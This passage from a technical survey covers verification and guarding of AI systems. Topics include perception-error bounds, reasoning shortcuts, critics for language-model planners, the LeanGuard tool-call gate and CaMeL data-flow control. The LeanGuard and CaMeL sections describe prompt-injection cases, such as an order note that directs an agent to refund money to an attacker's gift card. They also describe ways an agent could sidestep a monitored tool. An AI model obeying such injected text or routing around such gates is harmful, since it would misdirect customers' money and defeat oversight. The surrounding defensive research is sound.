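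Waite and colleagues trained their network on images with varying contrast, then tested it on blurred images, and the error bounds held. The blur was new to the network, but the calibration runs also used blurred images, so the experiment doesn't show that the bounds hold under conditions missing from calibration. The researchers leave to future work both calibration with a different controller and the transfer of guarantees from simulation to a real vehicle.

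Perception contracts have a similar gap. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody had studied these contracts, or related probabilistic models, under visual conditions different from those used to build the model. They propose a guarantee with two probabilities. The first is a lower limit on the probability that the system is safe if its perception error rates lie within the measured intervals. The second, which developers calculate from new labelled data, is the probability that the error rates in a new environment lie within those intervals.

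For example, suppose the original model allows a misreading rate of 2% to 8%. At a new airport, the network misreads 14 of 200 labelled images, or 7%. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate is within that range is about 65%. If the network had misread 30 images, the probability would be below 1%. The safety claim stays the same, but the developers now know how much confidence to place in it. Peper and colleagues' full calculation covers all the rates in the model at once. In their two simulated case studies, it reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones.

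This check requires images with known positions, so it helps before the aircraft moves to a new airport but not when fog arrives during a taxi run, because nobody labels images in service. The network's errors can then grow while the shield keeps using the old scores or confusion rates, and the aircraft can leave the taxiway. Similarly, the braking car hit its obstacle when the distance error exceeded the permitted 3 metres. A satellite navigation position could reveal these errors because it does not depend on the camera. A monitor could then stop the aircraft, but developers would still need labelled images from the fog to calculate a new bound.

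## Checking that learned concepts mean what their names say

Perception errors can be occasional misreadings, and developers can measure how often these occur. But a network can also apply a concept wrongly every time, for example by reporting a red light whenever it detects a pedestrian, and this may not show in the system's decisions. Developers of neurosymbolic systems often label only the final decisions, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. The network then has to learn what "pedestrian" and "red light" refer to without labels for them. Connecting such names to the right things is called symbol grounding.

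*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose its network reports a red light when it sees either one, and never reports a pedestrian. The car still makes every decision correctly. The manufacturer then adapts the software for an ambulance, which in an emergency may pass a red light if no pedestrian is on the road.

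| What the camera sees | What the network reports | Original rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Nothing | Stay moving | Stay moving |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go, towards the pedestrian |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Go, towards the pedestrian |

This is a leak, because the rules worked as written. The cause is a reasoning shortcut, in which the system learns concepts that satisfy every rule and give the right answers but have the wrong meanings. The system's explanations were false even before the ambulance rule was added, since it would have attributed a stop for a pedestrian to a red light.

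### Counting the possible meanings

In each of the four situations, the network could report nothing, a pedestrian, a red light or both. To get every decision right under the original rule, it must report nothing when the road is clear. In each of the other three situations, it can give any of the three reports that lead to a stop. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible assignments, only one of which has the right meanings. More images of the same four situations would not exclude any of the other 26, because all 27 produce the same decisions. With a third reason to stop, such as a fallen tree, the count rises to 7⁷ = 823,543.

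Training on more kinds of examples can rule out unintended meanings for learned concepts. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) consider a network that must assign the digits 0 to 3 to four kinds of image, using each digit once. Its training examples show only that a 0 and a 3 add up to 3, and that a 1 and a 2 do too. Of the 24 possible assignments, eight satisfy both sums, including one that swaps 1 and 2. Adding examples in which a 0 and a 1 add up to 1 leaves two assignments. Also adding examples in which a 0 and a 2 add up to 2 leaves only the intended one.

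### When the rules determine the meanings

Shortcuts arise from symmetries, which are changes of meaning that leave every training answer the same. The driving rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike, so the network can exchange them. Let g be the true concepts in an image, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rules that turn concepts into a decision. Then α is a shortcut if it differs from the true concepts somewhere and

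β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

Marconato and colleagues identify four factors that determine how many shortcuts exist:

- The rules. For two yes-or-no concepts with values 0 and 1, the formula 2C₁ + C₂ gives a different answer for each combination, so it allows no shortcuts if all four combinations appear in training. The rule "C₁ or C₂" gives the same answer for three of them.
- The data. What matters is which combinations of concepts appear, as with the additional sums.
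- The network family. If the rule asks whether two binary digits differ, an unrestricted network has 15 possible shortcuts. If one network has to read each digit separately, the only shortcut left is to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.
- The loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. Adding a penalty for failing to redraw the image from its concepts rules out merging two digits, but not swapping them.

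For the car, restricting the network so that one detector processes only the road and another only the traffic light would reduce the 27 assignments to one. But the system would first have to find the road users and traffic lights in the image, and that step can introduce errors.

Concepts are identifiable if only the right meanings achieve the best training result. According to a theorem by Marconato and colleagues, this holds when no shortcut of the form α exists and the system cannot improve its score by hedging between concepts that lead to different answers. The theorem also assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the decision.

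Checking whether any two concepts can be swapped can miss other ways to mislabel them without breaking the rules. In another example from Takemura and colleagues, the rules require the second digit to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0 satisfies both rules.

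### Possible and actual shortcuts

Takemura and colleagues used a logic solver to search for alternative meanings in eight benchmark tasks. They found possible shortcuts in all eight, and in six even when the network had to use each concept name exactly once. Each of the two driving tasks had at least 10,000 shortcuts, the limit at which the search stopped. The driving searches used only a few synthetic examples, so a full training set might exclude many of these shortcuts. No search took much more than half a second, so developers can run this check before training. But deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for every set.

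A network may not learn a shortcut even when one is possible. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) trained three standard neurosymbolic systems without concept labels. The systems correctly identified only 8–13% of digits in a restricted addition task and 35–39% of shapes and colours in a pattern task. These benchmarks were designed to expose shortcuts, and Marconato and colleagues say it is difficult to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications.

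A network can also satisfy an if-then rule by never making the "if" part true. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, removed the labels from all images of the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees, it is a 6. Of seven systems trained with this rule, four never recognised a 6, and a fifth recognised 8% of them. One of these systems never classified the rotated image as a 9 in the tests, so it never broke the rule. The two most successful systems recognised 92% and 98% of the 6s, but only 42% and 57% in a second collection of handwriting.

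Shortcuts may also make models less secure. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) found that models with shortcuts were more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, even when they were as accurate as other models.

### Extra information in concept scores

A network can recognise a concept correctly and still give it a score that carries information the concept's name does not mention. In a concept bottleneck model, a network scores named concepts, and a second, usually simple, learned layer predicts the answer from those scores. Suppose the network scores pedestrians at 0.91 on dry roads and 0.99 on wet ones. A person would read both scores as "pedestrian", but the final layer could use the difference to choose between gentle and hard braking. This is called concept leakage, and it does not always cause a safety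 failure.

Developers can measure it as the information that the scores give about the answer beyond what the true concepts give:

I(answer; scores | true concepts)

Suppose half of the pedestrian images require hard braking and half require gentle braking, depending only on whether the road is wet. Knowing that there is a pedestrian leaves one bit of uncertainty about how hard to brake. The scores remove that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit. Developers can estimate leakage by training one predictor on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then comparing their losses on new images.

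A simpler test is to round every score to 0 or 1 and measure how much accuracy falls, although rounding also removes information about uncertainty. Developers can also replace the scores with the true values. If this makes the answers worse, the final layer may have been relying on extra information in the scores. Sending only yes-or-no labels across the interface prevents the network from encoding extra information in the decimals, but the planner then cannot distinguish an uncertain pedestrian detection from a confident one.

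When the final layer is also learned, the concepts and the rules can be wrong together. Marconato and colleagues note that labelling the concepts can make them accurate without ensuring that the model learns the right rules.

### Checks and repairs

The simplest direct check is for people to label the concepts in a sample of images and compare their labels with the network's reports. One image of a pedestrian at a green light would reveal the error in the network that reports every pedestrian as a red light. But if pedestrians and red lights always appeared together in the sample, a network that swapped the two names would pass. If a network correctly reported all 300 pedestrians in a sample of scenes with green lights, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of pedestrians in similar scenes.

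Developers can also train on concept labels. According to Marconato and colleagues, this prevented all shortcuts in benchmarks with digits and simple shapes, but not in the driving benchmark BDD-OIA. In the worst case, the labels have to cover every combination of concepts, or about two million combinations for 21 yes-or-no concepts.

The number of concepts that need labels depends on the rules. Takemura and colleagues removed all possible shortcuts from each of four digit tasks by fixing the meaning of one or two outputs. On BDD-OIA, a driving task, their procedure had to fix all 21 outputs, and it failed on the other driving task.

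Prototypes make better use of a few labels. The network represents each image as a point, and a concept's prototype is the average of the points for its labelled examples. The network scores a new image by its distance from each prototype. The table shows Andolfi and Giunchiglia's F1 scores for one system, DeepProbLog. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false detections.

| Task | Labelled images | No concept labels | Pretrained on labelled images | Prototypes |
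|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition | One per digit | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Shapes and colours | One per concept | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 126 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Prototypes made a large difference for digits, but for shapes and colours, ordinary pretraining on altered copies of the labelled images worked almost as well. The driving score doubled but remained poor, and varied so much between runs that the improvement is uncertain. The method assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster, which is less likely for street scenes than for digits.

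Another repair is to train the network on several tasks that share concepts. If the car's developers include the ambulance rule during training, the network must distinguish a red light alone from any scene with a pedestrian. This reduces the 27 assignments to four, and the network reports every pedestrian under all four. Three of them can still be wrong about whether a scene with a pedestrian also has a red light, because neither rule's decision depends on it. Developers have to label the right decision for each task, but not the concepts. Marconato and colleagues report that this approach removed all shortcuts in digit-addition benchmarks, but they list no result for driving.

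Developers can also edit the rules. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule that a red and a green light cannot appear together. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights would then break this rule whenever someone crosses at a green light, if the training data include such scenes. The researchers list no experiments with this strategy, and some rules, such as those of addition, cannot be edited.

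Takemura and Inoue tested additional rules, together with matching examples, in a task with the digits 0 to 4. With four sums, the best systems identified 41% of digits correctly. Adding a fifth sum, 0 + 2 = 2, leaves the intended meanings as the only ones that fit. This raised one system's accuracy to 97% and another's to 68%, while two others stayed below 1%. With seven sums, the two successful systems exceeded 99%, but the other two still did not exceed 1%. Ruling out every shortcut in theory therefore does not ensure that training will find the right meanings, so developers still need a labelled sample.

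When ambiguity remains, an ensemble of networks can show which concepts are affected. The method BEARS trains several networks to fit the same decisions while encouraging them to use different concepts. One network might classify pedestrians as red lights and another might classify red lights as pedestrians, so their averaged prediction is uncertain for both. If all the networks agree about green lights, the averaged prediction for green lights stays confident. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten networks are enough. People can use the ensemble's uncertainty to choose which concepts to label, and this required fewer labels than using a standard system's own uncertainty. The ensemble doesn't remove the shortcut itself. Agreement among the networks is also weaker evidence than disagreement, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

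A single network often cannot express this kind of doubt. If it scores "pedestrian" and "red light" independently at 0.5 each, it assigns a 25% probability (0.5 × 0.5) to neither being present, and so to driving on. Training penalises that wrong decision, which pushes the network towards confidence in one of the two concepts.

### What a proof about named concepts is worth

Suppose a verifier proves that the car stops whenever its network reports a pedestrian. If the network never reports one, the theorem is true but protects nobody. A claim about real pedestrians needs two links:

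pedestrian present → network reports a pedestrian → car stops

The proof covers only the second link. If a labelled sample shows with 95% confidence that the network misses at most 1% of pedestrians, then the proof lets us conclude with the same confidence that the car stops for at least 99% of pedestrians in similar scenes. Without such a sample, the proof shows only that the car's decisions agree with its network's reports. Marconato and colleagues point out that the same problem affects verification tools that take their definition of a concept from a third party's trained network.

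Test drives can still show that the car stops for pedestrians under the original rule, even if its network mislabels them. But that evidence does not apply to the ambulance, even though the network is unchanged and the new rule is readable. Before the manufacturer adds the new rule, its developers need to test what the network reports for pedestrians at green lights and for red lights at empty crossings.

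## Placing a checker between a language model and its actions

The ambulance's rules could not check the network's labels against the road, but a checker for a language model can often look up the facts it needs in a problem description or an orders database. It can then guarantee that a plan or tool call satisfies its rules, whichever model proposed it.

### Generating plans and checking them

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, combine a language model with a set of checkers, which they call critics. Their design, LLM-Modulo, is a loop:

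1. The model receives a description of the problem and proposes a complete plan.
2. Each critic checks the plan against its own requirements, such as the order of actions or the budget.
3. If every critic responsible for correctness accepts the plan, the system returns it.
4. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again until it runs out of attempts.

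For classical planning problems, the critic can be VAL, a program that checks plans against a file written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). The file lists the preconditions and effects of every action. For example, driving a truck from Paris to London requires the truck to be in Paris and leaves it in London. VAL works through the plan one action at a time, checking that each action's preconditions hold and then applying its effects. At the end, it checks that the plan has reached the goal.

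The critics make the system sound, meaning it never returns a plan that breaks their rules. The model determines whether the system finds a plan at all. A model that produced random text would do no harm in this loop, but the system would almost never find a plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues let language models act as critics of style but not of correctness. In their experiments, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions to a graph-colouring puzzle than at finding them, and criticising its own answers made its results worse because it rejected correct ones. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports a similar result with four older models from OpenAI and Google. The agents acted in simulated worlds where a single inapplicable action ended the run. Without a critic, such actions ended 67% of runs on solvable tasks, compared with 66% when a second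 call to the same model reviewed every action. The critic also made agents use up their allowance of calls in 15% of runs, up from 0.6%.

Early models planned much better with feedback from a sound critic. Without feedback, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked on average. With feedback from the critic VAL, success reached 82% within 15 rounds in Blocks World, a block-stacking task, and 70% in a logistics task. When the researchers disguised the names in Blocks World, success reached only about 10% because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan.

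In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues repeated the experiment with o1-preview, an early reasoning model. On 110 hard block-stacking problems, it solved 23.65% alone and 98.2% within seven rounds. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, its success rate rose from 12.7% to 43.6%, while the cost of 55 puzzles rose from $43 to $203. Seven independent attempts, each with the same chance of success as the model alone, would solve 85% of the block-stacking problems (1 − 0.7635⁷) and 61% of the Sokoban puzzles. The model did better than this on block-stacking, so the feedback probably helped. It did worse on Sokoban, which suggests that it could not solve some puzzles however often it tried.

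When the loop fails, the user gets no plan instead of a wrong one. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) used the loop to raise GPT-4o's success at planning trips from 8.3% to 23.9% in ten rounds. For the other 76% of requests, it returned no itinerary. Such a failure does not show that the request was impossible, because VAL can reject a plan but cannot prove that no valid plan exists. Language models did little better in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tests, where they recognised an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 runs.

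### What a checker adds to stronger models

Some language models can now plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new planning tasks, using VAL only to score the answers. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner solved 234 on a single processor core, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

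Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 tasks, and the models' answers are not guaranteed to be valid. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, which would be tedious to check by hand.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared newer models with and without symbolic tools. With the tools, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 49.3% to 100% on logistics problems and from 21.3% to 90% on a warehouse task. Gemini 3 Flash solved 96.8% of the logistics problems without the tools and 97.5% with them. On three scheduling tasks, the tools changed neither model's results by more than a few points.

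These figures do not isolate the effect of a checker, because the assisted models translated each problem into PDDL and a conventional planner then found the plan. Another language model graded the answers, and regrading the same set changed the success rate by up to 12 points. Still, the results for Gemini 3 Flash suggest that a checker may barely raise a strong model's success rate, though it does provide assurance about each plan it accepts.

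### LeanGuard's rules for tool calls

A customer-service agent can rarely plan a whole conversation in advance, so its checker has to examine each action as it comes. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate written in Lean, the language AlphaProof uses for its proofs. Like the Cedar gateway, it examines each tool call before the tool runs.

LeanGuard treats the call as untrusted. It takes its evidence from an adapter, which is a program that reads the relevant facts from the company's database, and from a journal of earlier events. Text returned by a tool, such as a note on an order, never counts as evidence. The model therefore can't satisfy a rule by saying that the customer has agreed. The customer must confirm on a trusted screen, and the confirmation is valid once, for one exact action and one state of the database.

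The policy contains three kinds of rules. A permit places an action in a class that the agent may take. A requirement adds a condition, for example that the customer owns the order. A prohibition blocks an action outright, such as exporting passwords. LeanGuard combines them as follows:

allow ⇔ at least one permit holds ∧ every requirement holds ∧ no prohibition holds ∧ no check produced an error

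The last condition covers missing data. Suppose a rule allows a refund if the order has not already received one, and the refund record is missing. LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error and denies the call, whereas a carelessly written program might treat it as "no refund yet" and pay.

Rules can also require that a condition held at the previous relevant event, held at least once in the past, or has held ever since some event. Each requirement can apply to a single order or customer, so that reading one order's status does not authorise a change to another.

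### One refund request

Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp that she bought with a credit card. An attacker has added a note to the order saying that she approved a refund to gift card 77. This is a prompt injection, text meant to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. The model reads the note and proposes the refund. The table applies a simplified version of LeanGuard's retail rules to this proposal and to a later, corrected one.

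| Check | Source of evidence | Refund to gift card 77 | Refund to the credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may use the return tool (permit) | Policy | Passes | Passes |
| The customer has logged in and owns the order | Login and order records | Passes | Passes |
| The agent has already read the order's status | Journal | Passes | Passes |
| The order has arrived | Orders database | Passes | Passes |
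| The money goes to the original payment method or a gift card on the account | Order and account records | Fails | Passes |
| The customer has confirmed this exact return | Confirmation screen | Fails | Passes |
| No data are missing | All of these | Passes | Passes |
| Decision | | Deny | Allow |

After the first call, LeanGuard returns the two failed rules and a hint to ask the customer. She confirms a refund to her credit card, and the model submits the second call. If the database had returned no delivery status, LeanGuard would have denied that call too, even though the return was legitimate.

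LeanGuard records that the refund is under way before the tool runs. If the payment service then times out, the agent cannot simply send the refund again, because the customer's confirmation has already been used.

Sankar and colleagues also wrote a search that edits a denied call and proves that the policy allows the new version. When they replayed past denials, the search corrected 64 of the 65 returns that had failed because of their arguments. It did this by sending the money to the original payment method. The median search took 2 milliseconds. The search could not have supplied the customer's missing confirmation, and no agent has yet received one of these corrections during a task.

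### What the theorem guarantees

LeanGuard's soundness theorem states that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy's formal meaning. Sankar and colleagues define this meaning in a temporal logic, separately from the program, and prove that the program agrees with it for every possible history. Lean checks the proofs when developers build the policy, so the gate does not need a new proof for each call.

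The agent therefore cannot cause any change that the policy denies, provided that the gate's observations match the real state of the system and the record of consent matches the conversation. The proof does not cover either condition. If a courier wrongly marks the lamp as delivered, LeanGuard will allow a return for a lamp that never arrived. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes got the record of consent wrong, for instance by dropping the customer's limit on a payment.

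The second condition is that every consequential call passes through the gate. An agent that has a password for the payment system could send money without using the monitored refund tool. Shell access creates a similar problem, because a single command can do almost anything. LeanGuard blocks calls whose effects it cannot determine, and in one benchmark almost half of these were shell commands.

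Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee is only as good as the policy, which people can write incorrectly.

### Results on ordinary customer requests

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 simulated retail, air travel and telecoms tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench. The LeanGuard policies for these tasks contain 45 rules. One version of the gate returned only a notice that the agent's call had not run, while the other also returned the failed rule and a hint.

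| Measure | No gate | LeanGuard, denial only | LeanGuard, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Episodes flagged by a model judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The zeros follow from the design, since LeanGuard runs only the calls it has allowed. The 33 forbidden calls in the unguarded episodes are more informative because they show how much there was to prevent. They occurred in 28 of 1,390 episodes, or 2%. The true number could be higher, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had consented.

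The judge checked for violations of the benchmark's full written policy, part of which LeanGuard does not formalise. It was the largest of the five Qwen models, so it also graded its own episodes. In the version with reasons, it flagged 97 calls, all of which LeanGuard had allowed. For 60, the policy contained a relevant rule, but the judge assessed consent differently or lacked facts that the gate had. For example, it flagged roaming activations although the system's records showed that the phone was abroad. Another 34 concerned matters without a rule, such as transferring the customer to a human agent too early. The other three calls changed nothing. The 6.5% therefore doesn't measure LeanGuard's error rate or reliably count broken rules, and the judge may also have missed violations.

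Task success fell by 1.8 percentage points when the gate gave reasons for its denials and by 3.8 points when it denied calls without giving reasons. Only the larger drop is statistically significant. Most of the loss was in retail, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with reasons. This may be partly because one retail rule was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls across the two versions.

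Agents also recovered more often when a denial came with a reason. They later met the missing requirement and carried out 9.1% of the denied actions, compared with 5.5% after a denial without one. A low rate is partly desirable, because many of these were actions the agent should never take.

Two other guards, ToolSafe and Progent, did not significantly change how often forbidden calls took effect. But this comparison favours LeanGuard, since it counts violations of LeanGuard's own rules.

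### Attacks and the cost of a read-only gate

Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard against prompt injection on seven of the 14 domains in the DTap benchmark. A direct injection is part of the prompt given to the agent, while an indirect one is hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and that of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%.

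But the agents in this test could only read data. They had no authority to book a flight, place a trade or change a record, so they also failed most of the ordinary tasks that required such actions. The table shows four of the domains and the total for all seven.

| Domain | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | With LeanGuard | Direct attacks that succeeded, no gate | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
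| Telecoms | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0% | 64.3% | 0% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |
| All seven | 53.1% | 12.5% | 57.9% | 5.9% |

The travel result provides little evidence about the quality of the rules, because a gate that blocked every booking would do as well against attacks that need one. Telecoms provides the best evidence, since its ordinary tasks rarely involve changing anything. There, LeanGuard stopped nearly all direct attacks with no measurable loss of performance.

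The medical domain distorts the totals because the gate refused to register patients, and most later steps depended on registration. With this domain excluded, the gate lowers ordinary success from 60.2% to 24.3% and direct attack success from 59.9% to 2.5%. The rates also exclude episodes that ended without a verdict, 1,336 without the gate and 1,832 with it.

A retailer could not use a read-only gate for an agent that issues refunds. Allowing the agent to make payments would let it complete more ordinary tasks but also give attackers more to exploit. The DTap experiments do not measure this trade-off. All the tests also used simulated users, English-language tasks and a single family of fairly small models, so the results could differ for a larger model with real customers.

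### Controlling where data go

A gate like LeanGuard acts after an injection has already influenced the model. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tries to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it divides the work:

- A privileged model receives the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. It never reads untrusted text.
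- A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text, such as an address from an email. It has no access to tools.
- An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels.

Suppose a retailer's employee asks the agent to send a return form to the address in a courier's email. The program reads the email, extracts the address and sends the form. If the email also contains an instruction to refund $500, the agent doesn't issue the refund, because text in the email cannot add a step to the program. The email can still cause the quarantined model to return an attacker's address. But the address is labeled as coming from the email, so a policy can block sending customer data there unless the address is also in the company's directory.

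Computed values need labels too. In Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, a value computed from several others takes the label of the least trusted one. A policy can then block a payment if untrusted text influenced either the recipient or the amount. If the labels and policies are correct, and every tool call goes through the interpreter, data can reach only the tools and people that the policies allow.

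With the complete program available in advance, a checker can also verify some requirements that a gate cannot enforce, such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Nikolaou and colleagues convert the program into a finite set of states and use a model checker to examine every path through them. If some path contains a payment but no confirmation, the privileged model receives that path and revises the program before any tool runs. The conversion simplifies loops, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe program. Its approval covers only the program, so the confirmation could still fail to send.

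None of these checks ensures that the agent's answers are true. Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return the lamp, and the quarantined model reads "90 days" from an outdated product page when the limit is now 30. She is allowed to read the answer, so no data-flow policy blocks it. The label records that the answer came from the product page, but it cannot show that the page is right or that the model read it correctly.

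LeanGuard has the same gap. In its tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite the gate. LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything in any of these attacks, and in 158 it allowed no call at all. The harm was in the model's text, such as a wrong bill amount, an invented company policy or a manipulated diagnosis. In customer service and travel, attacks judged only on the agent's reply succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without the gate and 30.2% with it. A retailer can reduce this risk by having ordinary software insert amounts and deadlines from its database, but the model still writes the sentences around them.

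## Checking the specification and the world model

LeanGuard's theorem covers every call that the gate allows, but people had to write and review the policy the theorem refers to. Every verifier relies on a specification and a world model, and it cannot check for itself whether the specification matches what its owners want or whether the world model matches the system's surroundings.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

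Suppose the retailer promises that a customer who returns an item within 30 days gets back what she paid for it. Its developers want to prove that their refund program keeps this promise, so they need a formal version:

for every return, days ≤ 30 ⇒ refund = amount paid

A language model could write this line from the text of the policy, a task called autoformalisation. The table shows three mistakes it could make. In the example, the customer returns a lamp she bought in a sale for $60. Its list price is $100.

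| Mistake | Formal statement | A program that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | order closed ∧ return open ∧ days ≤ 30 ⇒ refund = amount paid | Any program, even one that always pays $1 million |
| Too weak | days ≤ 30 ⇒ refund ≤ amount paid | One that never refunds anything |
| Wrong quantity | days ≤ 30 ⇒ refund = list price | One that refunds $100 for the lamp |

If the retailer's system closes an order only when no return is open, no order can meet both of the extra conditions in the first row, though each looks harmless separately. The statement then has no cases in which it could fail, so it is true of every program.

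A verifier could correctly prove each of these statements about the program beside it. It only compares the program with the statement, and neither records what the retailer meant.

### How often translations go wrong

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes specification as the bottleneck in making agents safe. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, the planning language that VAL uses, kept the meaning of the original. Most translations were still valid PDDL, so a planner would have accepted them. The survey gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere.

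In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) tested whether two models that read the same text arrive at the same formal rule. The texts were the eligibility criteria of 96 clinical trials, which contain numerical limits such as an age range. One model translated the criteria into a formal condition in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The other read the text separately and wrote a program to decide who is eligible. It was given the names and types of the first model's variables but not the limits in the first model's condition. Dafny then checked whether the program always agreed with the condition.

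When GPT-4.1-mini played both roles, the two versions agreed on 59.3% of the documents that Maji could evaluate. They contradicted each other about a limit in 26.4%, and in 14.3% one version lacked a criterion that the other included. With a newer pair of models, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, the versions agreed on only 34.4% and contradicted each other on 42.7%.

These figures are not error rates, because some of the disagreement comes from the instructions. Maji told the first model to follow the exact wording and the second to infer limits that the text only implies. If a trial admits "adults", the first model would find no number, but the second may write "age ≥ 18". Both models may also misread a sentence in the same way, so agreement does not prove that a translation is right.

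Agreement is also weak evidence unless the translations are independent. In an earlier version of the experiment, both models received the same list of facts extracted from the text, and 50 of 52 documents passed on the first attempt. In the later version, one program passed only because it called the first model's condition instead of working out its own.

Developers can use disagreements between models to decide what a person should review. The retailer could have two models translate the refund policy separately, then use a solver to find a return for which the translations give different refunds. If one model wrote "amount paid" and the other wrote "list price", the solver might find the lamp, which would get a $60 refund under the first translation and $100 under the second. An employee who cannot read formal logic could say which refund is right.

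### Mechanical checks on a translation

Another option is to ask a language model whether a translation is faithful. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, combined this with checks that do not depend on a model's judgement. They were translating a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean, and they accepted a statement only if it passed all of the following:

- **Comparison by models.** One model compares the Lean statement with the original. A second translates the Lean back into English without seeing any comments, and a third compares that English with the source.
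- **Calculation.** A program samples values of the variables and computes both sides of the formula to high precision.
- **A vacuity test.** Once there is a proof, a program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, the conclusion played no part in it, and the assumptions probably contradict each other.

Mei and Douglas added the vacuity test after a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, two functions used in optics, passed the back-translation check. Its assumptions about the order and completeness of the list of zeros could not both hold, so the theorem was vacuous, like the first refund rule.

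The table compares the combined checks with a single GPT-5.5 judge on three sets of statements that experts or earlier researchers labelled right or wrong.

| Collection | Wrong among accepted, combined checks | Wrong among accepted, GPT-5.5 | Right statements flagged, combined checks | Right statements flagged, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Graduate mathematics | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
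| Undergraduate mathematics | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The share of wrong statements among those accepted depends on how many were wrong to begin with. In the special-functions collection, which Mei and Douglas assembled, 289 of the 471 statements were wrong, some of them deliberately. The combined checks accepted 5 of these, and the judge accepted 28. But with the combined checks, people also had to review almost half of the correct statements. That much review may be acceptable for a refund policy with a few dozen rules, but not for a system that translates every customer's request.

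The calculation can miss a wrong domain. If a formula fails only at isolated points and the program does not sample them, the statement passes.

Developers can run a version of each of these checks on the refund rule. To detect the vacuous version, they can use a solver to search for a return that meets all the conditions, and it will find none. To detect the weak version, they can write deliberately faulty programs and see whether the rule rejects them. The weak version would accept a program that never refunds anything. To detect the wrong quantity, they can apply the rule to past refunds that employees approved. This works only if the sample includes an item bought at a discount, since otherwise the list price and the amount paid are the same.

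### When a translation error costs only time

Some systems use unreliable translations safely. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents LORIS, a tool that proves properties of C programs containing a loop. Such proofs need a loop invariant, a fact that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass.

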